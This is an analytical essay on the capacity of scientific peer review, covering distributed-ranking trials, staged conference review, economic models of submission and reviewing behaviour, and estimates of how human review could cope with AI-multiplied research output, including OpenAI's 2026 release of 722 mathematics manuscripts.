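The rankings seem to be about as consistent as the panels' first scores. The typical spread of one proposal's ranks was 2.63 places under distributed review and 2.59 in a simulation based on panel members' scores before they met. Discussion lowered the panel figure to 2.40. Ranks drawn at random from 1 to 10 would have a standard deviation of about 2.9, so one person's ranking carries little information in either system, and the result depends on averaging ten of them.

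The European Southern Observatory (ESO) compared distributed review with panels on the same proposals, in a trial that did not affect who received telescope time. The 172 volunteers each entered a proposal and graded others. Agreement on which proposals belonged in the top quarter was about 40% under both methods, compared with 25% expected by chance. The ESO trial was small, but it is better evidence that the methods are equivalent than ALMA's comparison, because ALMA also began hiding applicants' names from reviewers when it switched methods.

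ALMA's results changed little for most groups under distributed review. Proposals led from North America and Europe ranked above average under both systems. East Asian proposals ranked better under distributed review, and the improvement grew from 2022 to 2025. Reviewers rated 10% of the written comments they saw in 2025 as low quality, with no difference between students and senior astronomers. If the poor reviews were spread randomly, about 65% of proposals received at least one among their ten reviews (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

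Applicants who review competing proposals have a reason to mark them down. Ranking limits the effect, because moving one proposal down moves another up. A reviewer who moves a rival from first to last in a set of ten worsens its average rank by only 0.9 places, and the reviewer's own proposal competes with about 1,600 others.

A smaller scheme needs stronger protection against reviewers who mark down their rivals. Merrifield and Saari suggested rewarding applicants whose rankings agree with the overall result, so that a reviewer who marked down a strong rival would lose the reward. The NSF tried this in 2013, when each applicant to one programme ranked seven proposals and could gain up to two places for agreement. But the reward also encourages applicants to guess what others will think. Parinaz Naghizadeh and Mingyan Liu argued in 2013 that it favours uncontroversial proposals and that two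 colluding applicants could do serious harm.

Partitioning the applicants removes the motive to rank others unfairly, because no reviewer competes with the people they rank. Suppose 100 applicants compete for 20 awards. The funder splits them at random into two groups of 50, has each group rank only the other's proposals, and funds the best ten from each. This method loses some accuracy, because if 13 of the best 20 proposals are in one group, three of them lose to weaker proposals in the other.

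Journals can't simply copy the astronomers' system, because a paper reports results and somebody has to check the proofs, data or code behind them. Reviewers of a telescope proposal judge whether a short plan deserves observing time. Ten quick rankings can show that astronomers find an idea promising, but they would not reveal an error in an analysis that none of the ten had examined.

### A staged conference, in simulation

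Arbuzov and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a design for large machine learning conferences. It ranks all the papers cheaply and keeps full reviews for the finalists. For every 1,000 submissions, the stages are:

| Stage | Papers in | Papers left | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model checks clarity and basic soundness | 1,000 | 800 | 0 |
| Peers rank short summaries in sets of ten | 800 | 300 | 1,600 |
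| Three peers review each finalist in full | 300 | 245 | 1,800 |

An AI model drafts each summary under four fixed headings (the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence), and the authors correct it. Every submission names one of its authors as a peer, who needs no past publications. Twenty peers rank each summary, spending about six minutes per summary.

The total is 3.4 hours per submission, compared with 6 hours for three full reviews of every paper. At NeurIPS 2026 that would have meant about 104,000 hours instead of 184,000. In the simulation, a paper whose true rank is between the top 3% and top 10% is accepted 95.5% of the time, compared with 74% today. A second run with different readers accepts 73% of the papers accepted in the first, compared with about half today.

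Most of the gain comes from the simulation's assumption that a peer's six-minute judgment of a summary is exactly as reliable as a two-hour review of the whole paper. Nobody has measured whether this is true. The twenty rankings of a paper take as long as one full review, but the simulation counts them as twenty reviews. By the averaging formula, two independent sets of twenty such judgments would correlate at 0.89, compared with 0.55 for two sets of three.

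Arbuzov and colleagues tested how wrong that assumption could be. If rankings of summaries are three times as noisy as full reviews, papers in the same tier are accepted 85.8% of the time. If readers of a paper share some of their errors, so that averaging can't remove them, the figure is 81.5%. The advantage disappears only when peers are about six times as noisy as today's reviewers in both their rankings and their full reviews. These margins are reassuring, but real readers could fail in ways the simulation leaves out, such as agreeing to favour each other's papers. The AI check has also not been tested against the low-effort submissions it is meant to stop.

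"True rank" here again reflects readers' shared judgment, so if fashionable topics impress them all, the simulation counts fashion as quality. Arbuzov and colleagues also worry that twenty quick rankings might favour work that is easy to summarise and hard to dispute.

In the simulation, giving each finalist one full review instead of three would take only 2.2 hours of reviewing per submission and choose papers equally well. Arbuzov and colleagues keep three so that a majority can settle a dispute about a flaw. The planted-error experiments give another reason to keep three. Three reviewers together miss far fewer errors than one, so cutting to one review would let more mistakes through even if the selection of papers were just as good.

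Accepted papers would still get three full reviews, so readers would lose little checking, but rejected authors would lose more. Of every 1,000 papers, 700 would get an AI report but no written review from a person. The 500 cut at the summary stage would also get a rough indication of their rank. Many of the 700 would go on to other venues without the corrections that reviewers now suggest.

### Reusing reviews and publishing first

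Reviewers also spend time on papers that others have already reviewed. In the 2020 estimate, rejected submissions accounted for 7.7 million of the 21.8 million reviews, or about 46 million hours. Always passing a rejected paper's reviews to its next journal could save up to 35% of reviewing time. The real saving would be smaller, because authors revise papers between submissions and some rejected papers are never submitted again.

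Some venues already share reviews. Review Commons, a service that ASAPbio and the European molecular biology organisation EMBO started in 2019, has papers reviewed before the authors choose a journal. ACL Rolling Review does the same for language-processing conferences. In a 2017 simulation by Kovanis and colleagues, which Arbuzov and colleagues cite, journals that shared reviews matched or beat the conventional system with far less reviewer time.

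Passing reviews to the next venue also passes on the bad ones. Resubmission wastes reviewing hours, but it also gives an unlucky paper another chance. If a strong paper has a 74% chance of acceptance each time, two independent attempts give it a 93% chance. It would lose that benefit if the second venue relied only on the old reviews.

It would be better for the second venue to keep the three old reviews and add one new one. Averages of four reviews correlate with each other at 0.62, compared with 0.55 for averages of three fresh reviews. Reviewers at the second venue would work on the paper for two hours instead of six. The editor would have to take into account that the old reviews describe an earlier version and that their scores will tend to be too low, because only rejected papers move on.

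*eLife*, a life sciences journal, stopped making a final accept-or-reject decision in 2023. Its editors still choose which submissions to send to reviewers, but the journal publishes all of them, along with the reviewers' reports and a short assessment. The assessment uses fixed terms to rate the importance of the findings and the strength of the evidence, with ratings for evidence ranging from "inadequate" to "exceptional". Reviewers' work is no longer wasted on papers that the journal later rejects, and readers can see the criticisms that most journals keep private.

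But authors can publish in *eLife* without correcting the problems that reviewers found, so the editors' first look is the only barrier to publication. Readers also have to read the assessment to learn whether the reviewers believed the result. In late 2024 Clarivate, which calculates journal impact factors, decided to stop giving *eLife* one because publication there no longer depended on the reviewers' approval. Universities in many countries use impact factors to judge researchers, so a change that mainly saves reviewers' time may harm the careers of authors who publish in *eLife*.

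## Models of review when papers become cheap to produce

The savings expected from submission caps and staged review depend on authors and reviewers behaving as before. But authors submit more when their chances improve, and reviewers may spend less time when the papers get worse. Three theoretical models from 2026 include such reactions and predict different problems as papers become easier to produce. One appeared in *PLOS Biology* in February, and the other two are preprints from October. Nobody has fitted any of them to data from real journals.

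### Authors who try their luck

Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, imagine a field with one elite journal and a mega-journal that publishes everything else. Each author has one finished paper and a rough idea of how good it is. Trying the elite journal costs effort and delay, and acceptance brings a reward. An author therefore submits only if

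chance of acceptance ≥ cost ÷ reward

If acceptance is worth five times what authors give up to submit, they submit whenever they think their chance of acceptance is at least 20%. The journal sends every submission to reviewers and accepts the highest-scoring papers until it is full.

Authors do part of a journal's selection themselves by not submitting weak papers. They know things about their papers that a reviewer may miss, and they reveal some of this when they decide where to submit. In an extreme version of the model, authors know exactly how good their papers are and can try any number of equally prestigious journals. Then only authors whose papers deserve a place in these journals submit, and they keep submitting until one accepts the paper. Authors do all the selecting in this case, and reviewers only keep a weak paper's chance of acceptance low enough that submitting it isn't worthwhile.

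Noisier reviews weaken self-selection because they raise a weak paper's chance of acceptance and lower a strong paper's. The table gives solutions to the equations for settings that Bergstrom and Gross use in their figures. The journal has room for 20% of all papers, and at the start authors and reviewers judge quality equally well.

| Setting | Chance of the least hopeful author who submits | Share of authors who submit | Journal's acceptance rate |
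|---|---|---|---|
| Reward is five times the cost | 20% | 55% | 37% |
| Same, but the typical review error doubles | 20% | 66% | 31% |
| Reward is ten times the cost | 10% | 74% | 27% |

The feedback loop comes from also assuming that reviews get less accurate as submissions rise. Editors who need more reviews either ask their best reviewers to do more or invite less suitable people. As judgments get noisier, more authors with weaker papers submit them in the hope of acceptance, and the reviewing load rises again.

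The effect of this loop depends heavily on how much noisier reviews get as more authors submit. In one example, Bergstrom and Gross let the typical review error grow by 0.1 for every additional 10% of authors who submit, on a scale where the standard deviation of papers' quality is 1. Suppose the reward is five times the cost, and some outside change makes another 10% of authors submit. The noisier reviews would draw in about 1.4% more, and those submissions would draw in another 0.2%. The total rise would settle at about 11.6%, so the loop would add about a sixth to the original increase.

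For the same reason, a one-time surge in submissions eventually fades. It fades slowly because reviews stay noisy for a while, which keeps attracting hopeful authors. Bergstrom and Gross suggest that this may explain why reviewers' behaviour has been slow to recover since the covid-19 pandemic.

A tipping point requires a much stronger loop, in which each new group of submissions draws in a group larger than itself. *AI-Assisted Reviewing is Necessary for Avoiding the Review Death Spiral* (Liu and Tan, 2026) derives a tipping point from a variant of the model in which the noise stays constant until submissions exceed reviewers' capacity, then grows in proportion to the overload. As the cost of submitting falls, submissions rise gradually until the healthy equilibrium disappears, and then almost everyone submits. In the paper's projection of current trends, the cost falls from 0.20 to 0.08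 while reviewing barely changes, and the share of authors who submit jumps from 53% to 99.9%. The average quality of accepted papers falls from 0.447 to 0.346. The average for all papers is about 0.29, so accepted papers lose nearly two-thirds of their lead over it.

Liu and Tan also find that doubling reviewer capacity does not reverse the collapse, while roughly halving the basic noise in reviews does. They conclude that only AI-assisted reviewing can save the system. I would not rely on either claim. As they describe the model, a single number sets both how many papers reviewers can handle and how many the journal accepts, so adding reviewers also raises the number of acceptances, which attracts more submissions. The model shows that more accurate reviews would help, but it gives no evidence that AI can provide them. Bergstrom and Gross argue that journals could break the loop by paying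 enough good reviewers to keep accuracy constant.

Competition between journals strengthens the loop. When there are several elite journals, a rejected author can try the next one, and because authors learn little from noisy reviews about whether their paper deserved rejection, more of them keep trying. Journals that share reviewers also desk-reject too few papers, because each journal gets the full benefit of the reviews it requests, while the resulting reviewer fatigue affects all of them.

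Suppose there is one potential reviewer per paper, and reviewers range evenly from very helpful to so unreliable that the editor would do better to desk-reject the paper. A single journal would use the better half of the reviewers and desk-reject half its papers. Under Bergstrom and Gross's formula for this case, four competing journals would together send 80% of papers out for review, and the total benefit from reviewing would be about a third lower than with a single journal.

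The weakest assumption is that a heavier load makes reviews noisier, because the whole loop depends on it and hardly anyone has measured it. Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026), in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, estimated the noise in ICLR's reviews from 2017 to 2025 and present the result as support for this link. But most of their analysis assumes a very steep link, under which rejecting 10% of submissions at random would cut the noise in the remaining reviews by 57% (0.9⁸ = 0.43). They acknowledge that the limited data make precise calibration difficult. They also cite the two NeurIPS experiments, in which committees disagreed about as often after submissions had grown fivefold. NeurIPS had recruited many more reviewers by then, so this result does not rule out a link between noise and the number of papers each reviewer reads.

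Bergstrom and Gross also treat the quality of each paper as given, so their model leaves out the possibility that an author who can produce a passable manuscript in a day will put less work into each one.

### Readers who go by reputation

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, starts from the reader, who may be a referee, an editor or anyone deciding whether to use a result. The reader knows the author's reputation and chooses whether to ignore the paper, check it or trust it without checking. Four quantities determine the choice:

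- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the author's reputation, meaning the probability that a paper by this author is correct
- V is the value of using a correct result
- D is the damage from using a wrong one
- c is the cost of checking one paper

A reader who ignores the paper gains 0. One who checks it, and uses it only if it is correct, gains ρV − c on average, and one who trusts it without checking gains ρV − (1 − ρ)D. Checking is therefore at least as good as ignoring if ρV is at least c, and at least as good as trusting if the expected damage (1 − ρ)D is at least c. So readers ignore authors whose reputation ρ is below c/V, trust those above 1 − c/D, and check the ones in between.

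Kuhle illustrates the rule with V = 1 and D = 2, so a wrong result does twice as much harm as a correct one does good. If checking costs 0.2, the cut-offs are 0.2 and 0.9. If it costs 0.6, they are 0.6 and 0.7.

| Author's reputation | Checking costs 0.2 | Checking costs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | checked | ignored |
| 0.65 | checked | checked |
| 0.80 | checked | trusted |
| 0.95 | trusted | trusted |

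When checking takes a lot of effort, readers ignore an unknown author whose papers are right half the time, and they accept an established author's papers unchecked even though 20% of them are wrong. The reputation cut-offs for ignoring and trusting an author meet when c reaches VD/(V + D), which is 2/3 in this example. Above that value of c, readers check nothing. They trust every author whose reputation is above D/(V + D), also 2/3 here, and ignore the rest.

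Readers have a fixed number of hours for checking papers. When papers become easier to write, authors produce more of them, and even authors whose work is ignored keep writing because a longer publication list helps them get hired. Readers can't check more papers than before, so they give up more when they check one paper instead of another.

In Kuhle's example, reputations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the private benefit of writing a paper equals the extra benefit of having it used. When writing becomes about 85% cheaper, the cost of checking rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Authors produce six times as many papers, and the share that readers check falls from 73% to 12%. The shares that readers trust or ignore without checking each rise from about 13% to 44%. Among the trusted papers, the share that is wrong rises from 5% to 15%.

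Everything in the model depends on one ratio:

(readers' total attention × cost of writing a paper) ÷ attention needed to check a paper

If the cost of writing a paper and the attention needed to check it both fall by a factor of ten, their ratio doesn't change, and readers ignore and trust the same authors as before. Readers check a wider group of authors only if the attention needed falls by a larger factor than the cost of writing. In one of Kuhle's scenarios, the cost of writing halves while the attention needed for a check falls by three-quarters. The ratio doubles from 0.75 to 1.5, after which readers check every paper. Doubling the reviewing hours would have the same effect as halving the attention needed per check.

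For a journal, ignoring a paper means desk-rejecting it, checking it means sending it to referees, and trusting it means accepting it because of the author's name. Kuhle points to a 2022 experiment by Huber and colleagues in which referees judged the same paper with different author information. Of those shown only the co-author who was a Nobel laureate, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those shown no name and 65% of those shown only a junior co-author. The experiment shows that names affect verdicts, but because these referees did assess the paper, it doesn't show that journals check famous authors less, or that they do so more often as submissions rise.

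The least convincing assumption is that reputations stay fixed. In the model, an established author who writes six times as many papers, none of which anyone checks, remains as reliable as before. In reality, such an author might get careless, and readers who relied on the mistakes would eventually think less of the author.

The basic model also assumes perfect checking, which is unrealistic, and imperfect checking makes the results worse. If a check catches only a fraction of wrong papers, the cost at which readers stop checking falls to that fraction of its original value. Suppose a check exposes three in ten wrong papers, roughly the rate at which *BMJ* reviewers caught individual major errors. Readers in the example would then stop checking at a cost of 0.2 instead of 0.67, and 0.2 is the cost in the table's cheap case.

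### Editors who lose a signal of quality

In the models above, the problem is too many papers. In Achim's model, a problem can arise even if the number of authors and papers stays the same. Researchers know how good their work is and the editor does not, but the editor can see a paper's scope, meaning how ambitious and extensive it is. Broad projects have been hard to carry out, especially for weaker researchers, so scope has served as evidence of quality.

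In the model, the editor announces how closely reviewers will examine papers of each scope. Authors want close review because they gain from a result only to the extent that review establishes it. The editor can therefore offer ambitious papers more valuable review, and weaker researchers will not imitate them as long as the extra work outweighs what they would gain.

Suppose a broad project takes a weaker researcher 10 weeks longer than a narrow one. The editor can then give broad papers an advantage in review worth up to 10 weeks of work without drawing weaker researchers into broad projects. If AI cuts the difference to 2 weeks, the editor has three choices. The editor can demand five times as much additional scope, which restores the deterrent but forces reviewers to read all the extra material. The editor can also shrink the advantage until it is worth only 2 weeks, or stop distinguishing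 between the papers and review them all alike.

Every option wastes some of the reviewers' time. When the editor keeps strong and weak papers distinguishable, the strongest get too little scrutiny, because reviewing ambitious papers more closely would attract imitators. The weakest get too much, because careful review keeps their authors content to submit modest papers. Achim proves that the editor cannot preserve a fixed advantage for stronger work indefinitely, because as papers become easier to produce, doing so eventually takes more reviewing time than any fixed budget allows.

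Reviewers in the model volunteer their hours according to how much an average hour contributes to science. As more of those hours go to the wrong papers, they volunteer fewer, which adds to the loss. With the simplest assumption about what their time costs them, the loss grows by a factor of

2 ÷ (2 − e)

where e is the percentage gain in verified knowledge from 1% more reviewing time. If e is 0.5, an initial loss of 3% becomes a loss of 4%.

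The model's main result is that beyond some level of technology, making papers even easier to produce never increases reviewing time or verified knowledge and may reduce both, even when the editor uses the best possible policy. Any loss comes entirely from the editor's inability to observe quality directly. If the editor could do so, the same technology would raise both or leave them unchanged.

Achim proves a continuing decline in verified knowledge only under extra conditions, broadly that reviewers save time by giving stronger researchers broader projects and lighter scrutiny. Without these conditions, the decline may level off, with the editor treating all papers alike. The proof does not show where the threshold lies, so journals may be far from it or already past it. Even a decline would not necessarily leave society worse off, because research also takes fewer resources to produce.

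The assumption that editors learn about quality only from scope is hard to accept, because editors also see authors' previous work and colleagues' comments on preprints, and they can ask for data and code. The model's account of reviewers is easier to defend, since many reviewers say that a paper's expected contribution matters to them. But reviewers were accepting a falling share of invitations long before AI could write papers, so this mechanism cannot explain most of the decline so far.

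### What the models recommend

| Remedy | Bergstrom and Gross | Kuhle | Achim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission fees | deter weak papers, but favour rich institutions | not in the model | work if they rise with scope |
| Better early screening | desk rejection helps, but competing journals use it too little | screening by reputation shuts out unknown authors | helps, and becomes more valuable as papers get cheaper |
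| Better or cheaper checking | accurate reviews bring back self-selection | widens the checked group only if it outpaces cheaper writing | raises verified knowledge or leaves it unchanged |
| More reviewing time | paying good reviewers could break the loop | same effect as cheaper checking | charging authors for reviewers' time could remove the loss |

The disagreement about fees comes from how many journals each model contains. Achim models a single editor, who can charge more for broader papers and so replace the deterrent that AI has removed. In his example with two kinds of researcher, this fee fully restores the result the editor would reach by observing quality. A flat fee, which is what journals usually charge, would only discourage some people from submitting. Bergstrom and Gross expect rival journals to undercut any journal that raises the cost of submitting. They suspect that the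 strongest authors would leave, since they do well against many competitors, and that weaker ones would come for better odds of acceptance. Authors could also respond to a fee based on scope by splitting a broad paper into several narrow ones.

Early screening creates a sharper conflict between directing reviewers well and staying open to newcomers. In Achim's model, any reliable clue that authors cannot fake lets the editor direct reviewers better, and an author's record is an obvious candidate. But a journal that uses the record as Kuhle describes shuts out people who have none. It could reduce the conflict by screening on something newcomers can also supply, such as code that runs.

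Making papers easier to check has the widest support, but AI can do the checking only if its mistakes differ from those in the papers. Kuhle considers readers who ask an AI system what most papers on a question conclude. Suppose 80% of independent papers are right, while the rest of the literature copies one AI system's answer. When that answer is wrong, the summary still gives the right conclusion as long as copied papers make up less than 37.5% of the literature. If an AI referee also rejects half of the papers that disagree with it, the limit falls to about 17%. If it rejects more than three-quarters of them, the summary repeats the AI system's mistakes even when no papers have copied it. Human reviewers would still have to supply the independent judgment that such a system lacks.

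Bergstrom and Gross also suggest remedies that need no new technology. Journals could share reviews, editors could decide on revised papers themselves instead of sending them back to reviewers, and universities could attach less prestige to elite journals. In their model, cutting the reward from ten times the cost to five lowers the share of authors who submit from 74% to 55%. But no university or journal can change that reward alone, and Bergstrom and Gross are not sure that science as a whole would gain, because the reward also motivates people to take on difficult research.

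### Observations that would separate the models

Kuhle's model makes the most distinctive prediction, because it concerns who gets reviewed. It predicts that as submissions rise, journals will desk-reject more newcomers and examine established authors less closely. ICLR's limit on papers from new authors and arXiv's endorsement rule are consistent with the first part, though neither was a test of the model. The rise in desk rejections across ScholarOne does not settle it, because the totals do not distinguish newcomers from established authors. Testing the second part requires data that few journals publish, such as the number and length of referee reports by authors' publication record.

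A venue where AI writing spreads but the number of papers per reviewer stays constant would help to distinguish the other two models. If overload is the problem, as Bergstrom and Gross assume, reviewers there should agree as often as before. If Achim is right, they should still become less willing to review, because an average hour of reviewing would achieve less. Scope should also become a poorer guide to quality, which researchers could check by testing whether the number of experiments in a submission still predicts how well its results hold up.

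The link between load and noise is the easiest to test. A conference could randomly assign some reviewers two papers and others six, then compare how often independent reviewers in each group agree. If agreement is the same in both groups, the feedback loop is weak at those workloads. If agreement is much lower in the six-paper group, the conference would also learn how many reviewers it needs to recruit before its next deadline.

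## How far human review could scale if AI multiplied research output

None of the models of easily produced papers gives the multiple of current research output at which human review would fail. The figures on reviewers' hours and on the savings from each reform allow a rough estimate, though several steps require guesses. The release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 provides a partial test of that estimate.

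### How quickly the load doubles

ScholarOne's pool of reviewers grew by about 6.4% a year between 2018 and 2025. For submissions, 25% a year is a fair middle figure between the recent growth at Elsevier and at Springer Nature. If both rates continue, then

years until each reviewer's load doubles = ln 2 ÷ ln(1.25 ÷ 1.064) = 4.3

The result is very sensitive to the growth of submissions.

| Yearly growth in submissions | Years until the load doubles |
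|---|---|
| 10% | 21 |
| 25% | 4.3 |
| 33%, as at ScholarOne's journals in early 2026 | 3.1 |
| 42%, as at NeurIPS in 2026 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 1.1 |

The load would double sooner than these estimates if new members of the reviewer pool do little reviewing. On ScholarOne, the number of reviews people agreed to write hardly changed between 2018 and 2024, and if that supply stays flat, growth of 25% a year doubles the load in 3.1 years. The load would take longer to double if editors keep increasing the share of submissions they reject without review.

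Most reviewers could bear a doubled load. Aczel and colleagues, citing Publons, report that the average reviewer completes 4.73 reviews a year. At six hours each, that takes about 28 hours a year. Twice as many reviews would take about 57 hours, or a week and a half of full-time work.

### When total hours would run out

In *Have we already hit the peer review breaking point?*, Hahnel assumes that roughly 20 million active researchers could serve as reviewers. The figure is a round number, not an official count, but it is plausible if it includes everyone who publishes. Kovanis and colleagues counted 6.4 million co-authors of biomedical articles in 2015, which scales to about 14.5 million across all fields.

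Twenty million people working 1,767 hours a year work 35.3 billion hours in total. The 131 million hours spent on reviewing in 2020 were 0.37% of that. The table repeats the calculation for larger research outputs and for two smaller groups of people. The first is the half of the 20 million assumed to do research full time. The second is the 4.6 million people needed to write 2020's 21.8 million reviews at 4.73 each.

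| Research output compared with 2020 | Share of 20 million people's time | Share of 10 million people's time | Share of 4.6 million people's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.37% | 0.74% | 1.6% |
| 2 times | 0.74% | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| 10 times | 3.7% | 7.4% | 16% |
| 100 times | 37% | 74% | 161% |

Hahnel is much more pessimistic, but his own figures don't support his conclusion. He expects a tenfold rise in publications to require 200 to 300 million reviews a year, and concludes that researchers could not keep up even if everyone with a doctorate reviewed for their entire career. Divided among 20 million people, 300 million reviews would be 15 each, which would take 90 hours, or about 5% of a working year.

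Researchers would eventually run out of hours for reviewing, but when that happens depends on how much research they are willing to give up. If reviewing could take at most a tenth of their time, all 20 million could handle about 27 times the output of 2020, and the 4.6 million could handle about six times. At 100 times the 2020 output, the 20 million would spend more than a third of their time reviewing, and the 4.6 million would need more hours than they work.

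### What would run out sooner

These averages assume that reviewing is spread evenly, which journals have never achieved. In Kovanis and colleagues' estimate for biomedicine, the busiest 5% of reviewers already spent at least 13% of their research time reviewing. If the work stayed as concentrated, reviewing would take up a third of their research time when output had grown about 2.6-fold, and all of it before output had grown eightfold. Editors would have to find other reviewers long before then.

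Those other people may decline, as most invited reviewers already do. The spare hours of people who decline, or whom no editor knows, count towards the 35.3 billion but produce no reports.

Expertise is the tightest limit because it doesn't transfer between fields. Suppose 50 people in the world can judge papers on a narrow topic, and journals publish 100 such papers a year. At 28 reviewing hours per published article, each expert spends 56 hours a year reviewing. If output grows tenfold, each would need 560 hours, nearly a third of a working year, even though the worldwide average would still be under 4%.

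AI also raises output unevenly across fields, and arXiv's artificial-intelligence category has grown far faster than high-energy theory. A field could therefore run out of review capacity when total scientific output had grown by only half. Historians or chemists with time to spare could do little to help its reviewers.

### How large an increase people could absorb

Reforms can increase human review capacity by recruiting more reviewers, getting more of them to accept requests, and reducing the hours each submission takes. These gains multiply, and the table gives a low and a high estimate for each, based on the trials and simulations of recruitment, pay and triage.

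| Change | Low | High | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inviting people in regions that editors neglect | 1.1 | 1.35 | Publons' data up to 2017, with the low figure a guess |
| Paying reviewers | 1.0 | 1.18 | the $250 trial at *Critical Care Medicine* |
| Triage and distributed ranking | 1.22 | 1.76 | AAAI's two-round trial, and the staged conference simulated by Arbuzov and colleagues |
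| All three together | 1.3 | 2.8 | |

The low figure for neglected regions accounts for reviewers who have joined from South and Southeast Asia since 2017. The low figure for pay assumes that reviewers take the paid hours from time they would have spent reviewing for other journals. The high figure for triage already includes distributed review, because distributed review is part of the simulated conference.

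Human reviewers could probably handle 1.3 to 2.8 times the current number of submissions while still giving accepted papers roughly the checking they get now. The upper end is generous because it uses the best result for every reform, including one from a simulation whose main assumption nobody has tested. Many journals have also used up part of the gain already, since their editors desk-reject far more papers than they did in 2022.

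These are one-time gains. If submissions grew by 25% a year and review capacity did not otherwise grow, submissions would outgrow a 1.3-fold increase in capacity in a little over a year and a 2.8-fold increase in less than five years.

Universities could increase review capacity by treating reviewing as part of the job. If that doubled the hours each reviewer spent, the range would become about 2.7 to 5.6. No trial has tested whether it would have that effect, and journal editors in Australia report that universities there are doing the opposite.

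### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, covering 372 groups of results in fields from algebra to theoretical computer science. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing cost at about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) converts this very roughly into $100 to $1,000 per result. At the American academic wage of about $69 an hour, even $1,000 would pay for less than 15 hours of an expert's time to check a result.

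The release contained less than 2% as many manuscripts as arXiv had received the month before. Two reports on each manuscript, at six hours a report, would take about 8,700 hours, or a year's work for five people. At 100 hours a report, they would take 82 people a year. If total hours were the constraint, mathematicians could easily have reviewed the manuscripts.

There appears to be no public count of how many experts have examined them. More than three dozen mathematicians gave The Verge their reactions within three days, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), but a reaction may involve no checking. It is easier to establish how long particular checks took.

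| What people checked | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| One OpenAI manuscript with a sign error | OpenAI withdrew it and two that depended on it | a day |
| 14 other OpenAI manuscripts | OpenAI revised them | about two days |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, released in September | the formal proof does not match the paper | four weeks |
| OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture | still unchecked in late November | over seven weeks so far |
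| A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician produced with AI | reportedly verified | about a week |

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports the withdrawals. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that the 14 revisions dealt with proofs, hypotheses, statements and citations. Together, the three withdrawn and 14 revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. The share with problems is at least that high, since nobody knows how many of the other manuscripts anyone had read closely by then.

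The Riemann check is thinly sourced. The report comes from 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, which also draws on another Russian newspaper. If the report is right, experts can quickly check an AI-assisted proof that settles the most famous question in their field. By contrast, the same readers had to divide their time among the 722 manuscripts.

The same article quotes Dongryul Kim, a number theorist whose work the Hodge proof has simplified. He said he did not know whether anyone understood the proof "even today". So at least one researcher was benefiting from a result that experts had not yet confirmed.

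About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a proof assistant. A person has to read the argument for the rest, and those results worry Andrew Sutherland of MIT most. He expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable and some to contain serious errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

People still need to check the Lean proofs too. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues reported that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI's model developed the Navier–Stokes proof in about 88 hours and formalised and verified it in 17, but a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code and the paper do not correspond. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code still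 reflects a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

Bad writing slowed the work. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) said a paper on one of his favourite problems would have gone "straight into the bin" at a journal. Human triage would have quickly removed these papers, along with any correct theorems in them.

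Some mathematicians were also unwilling to take part. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop collaborating with OpenAI. The company has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results, which might persuade some of them to work with it again.

In May 2026 OpenAI privately sent mathematicians an earlier result, its model's solution to a geometry problem that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, and nine of them wrote a 19-page companion paper, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Checking each of the 372 groups of results as carefully would mean filling 3,348 places on nine-person teams with people who know the right specialities.

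All of this fits the estimate that expertise and willingness run out well before hours do. But the test is harsh, because most papers are much easier to judge than a claimed solution to a famous problem. Mathematicians often need months or years to accept a major result that another person has proved, so seven weeks is too short to call the checking a failure.

### How much of the output needs checking

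Many additional papers do not deserve as much attention as today's papers get, so multiplying today's review hours by the number of papers overestimates the reviewing needed. Editors on ScholarOne rejected most of the additional submissions they received between 2022 and 2025.

If research output grew tenfold but the number of claims anyone wanted to rely on only doubled, reviewers would need to do about twice as much work, though someone would still have to pick out those claims. Spending ten minutes on each of 47 million papers, ten times the number published in 2020, would take about 8 million hours, or 6% of current reviewing time. This is the strongest reason to think that human review could keep up with a very large increase in output. But it depends on ten minutes being enough to pick out the right claims, and polished AI prose has made quick judgments less reliable.

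AI might instead produce fewer but larger results, and then counting papers would understate the work of reviewing them. OpenAI announced in late October that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, a famous question about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. The proof is 1,147 pages long. At an hour per page, reading it would take about two-thirds of a working year, yet it would count as one journal submission. OpenAI has given the proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. But checking a large result may also be a better use of reviewers' time than checking a hundred small papers, because more people can build on it afterward.

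Richard Smith and others would leave most papers unreviewed until somebody wanted to use them. This would save the most hours, and it works if users check papers before building on them. Kim's comment suggests they may not. Unchecked mistakes can also spread to other papers, as when the sign error invalidated two dependent papers in the same release.

### What AI help changes

AI systems could increase review capacity by cutting the human hours that each submission needs. In Silverchair's survey, 53% of reviewers said they used AI for peer review tasks, most of them without guidance from a publisher. How much time this saves is unknown. If AI cut a six-hour review to four hours of equally careful work, capacity would rise by half, but saving those two hours by reading less of the paper would not increase capacity for equally careful review.

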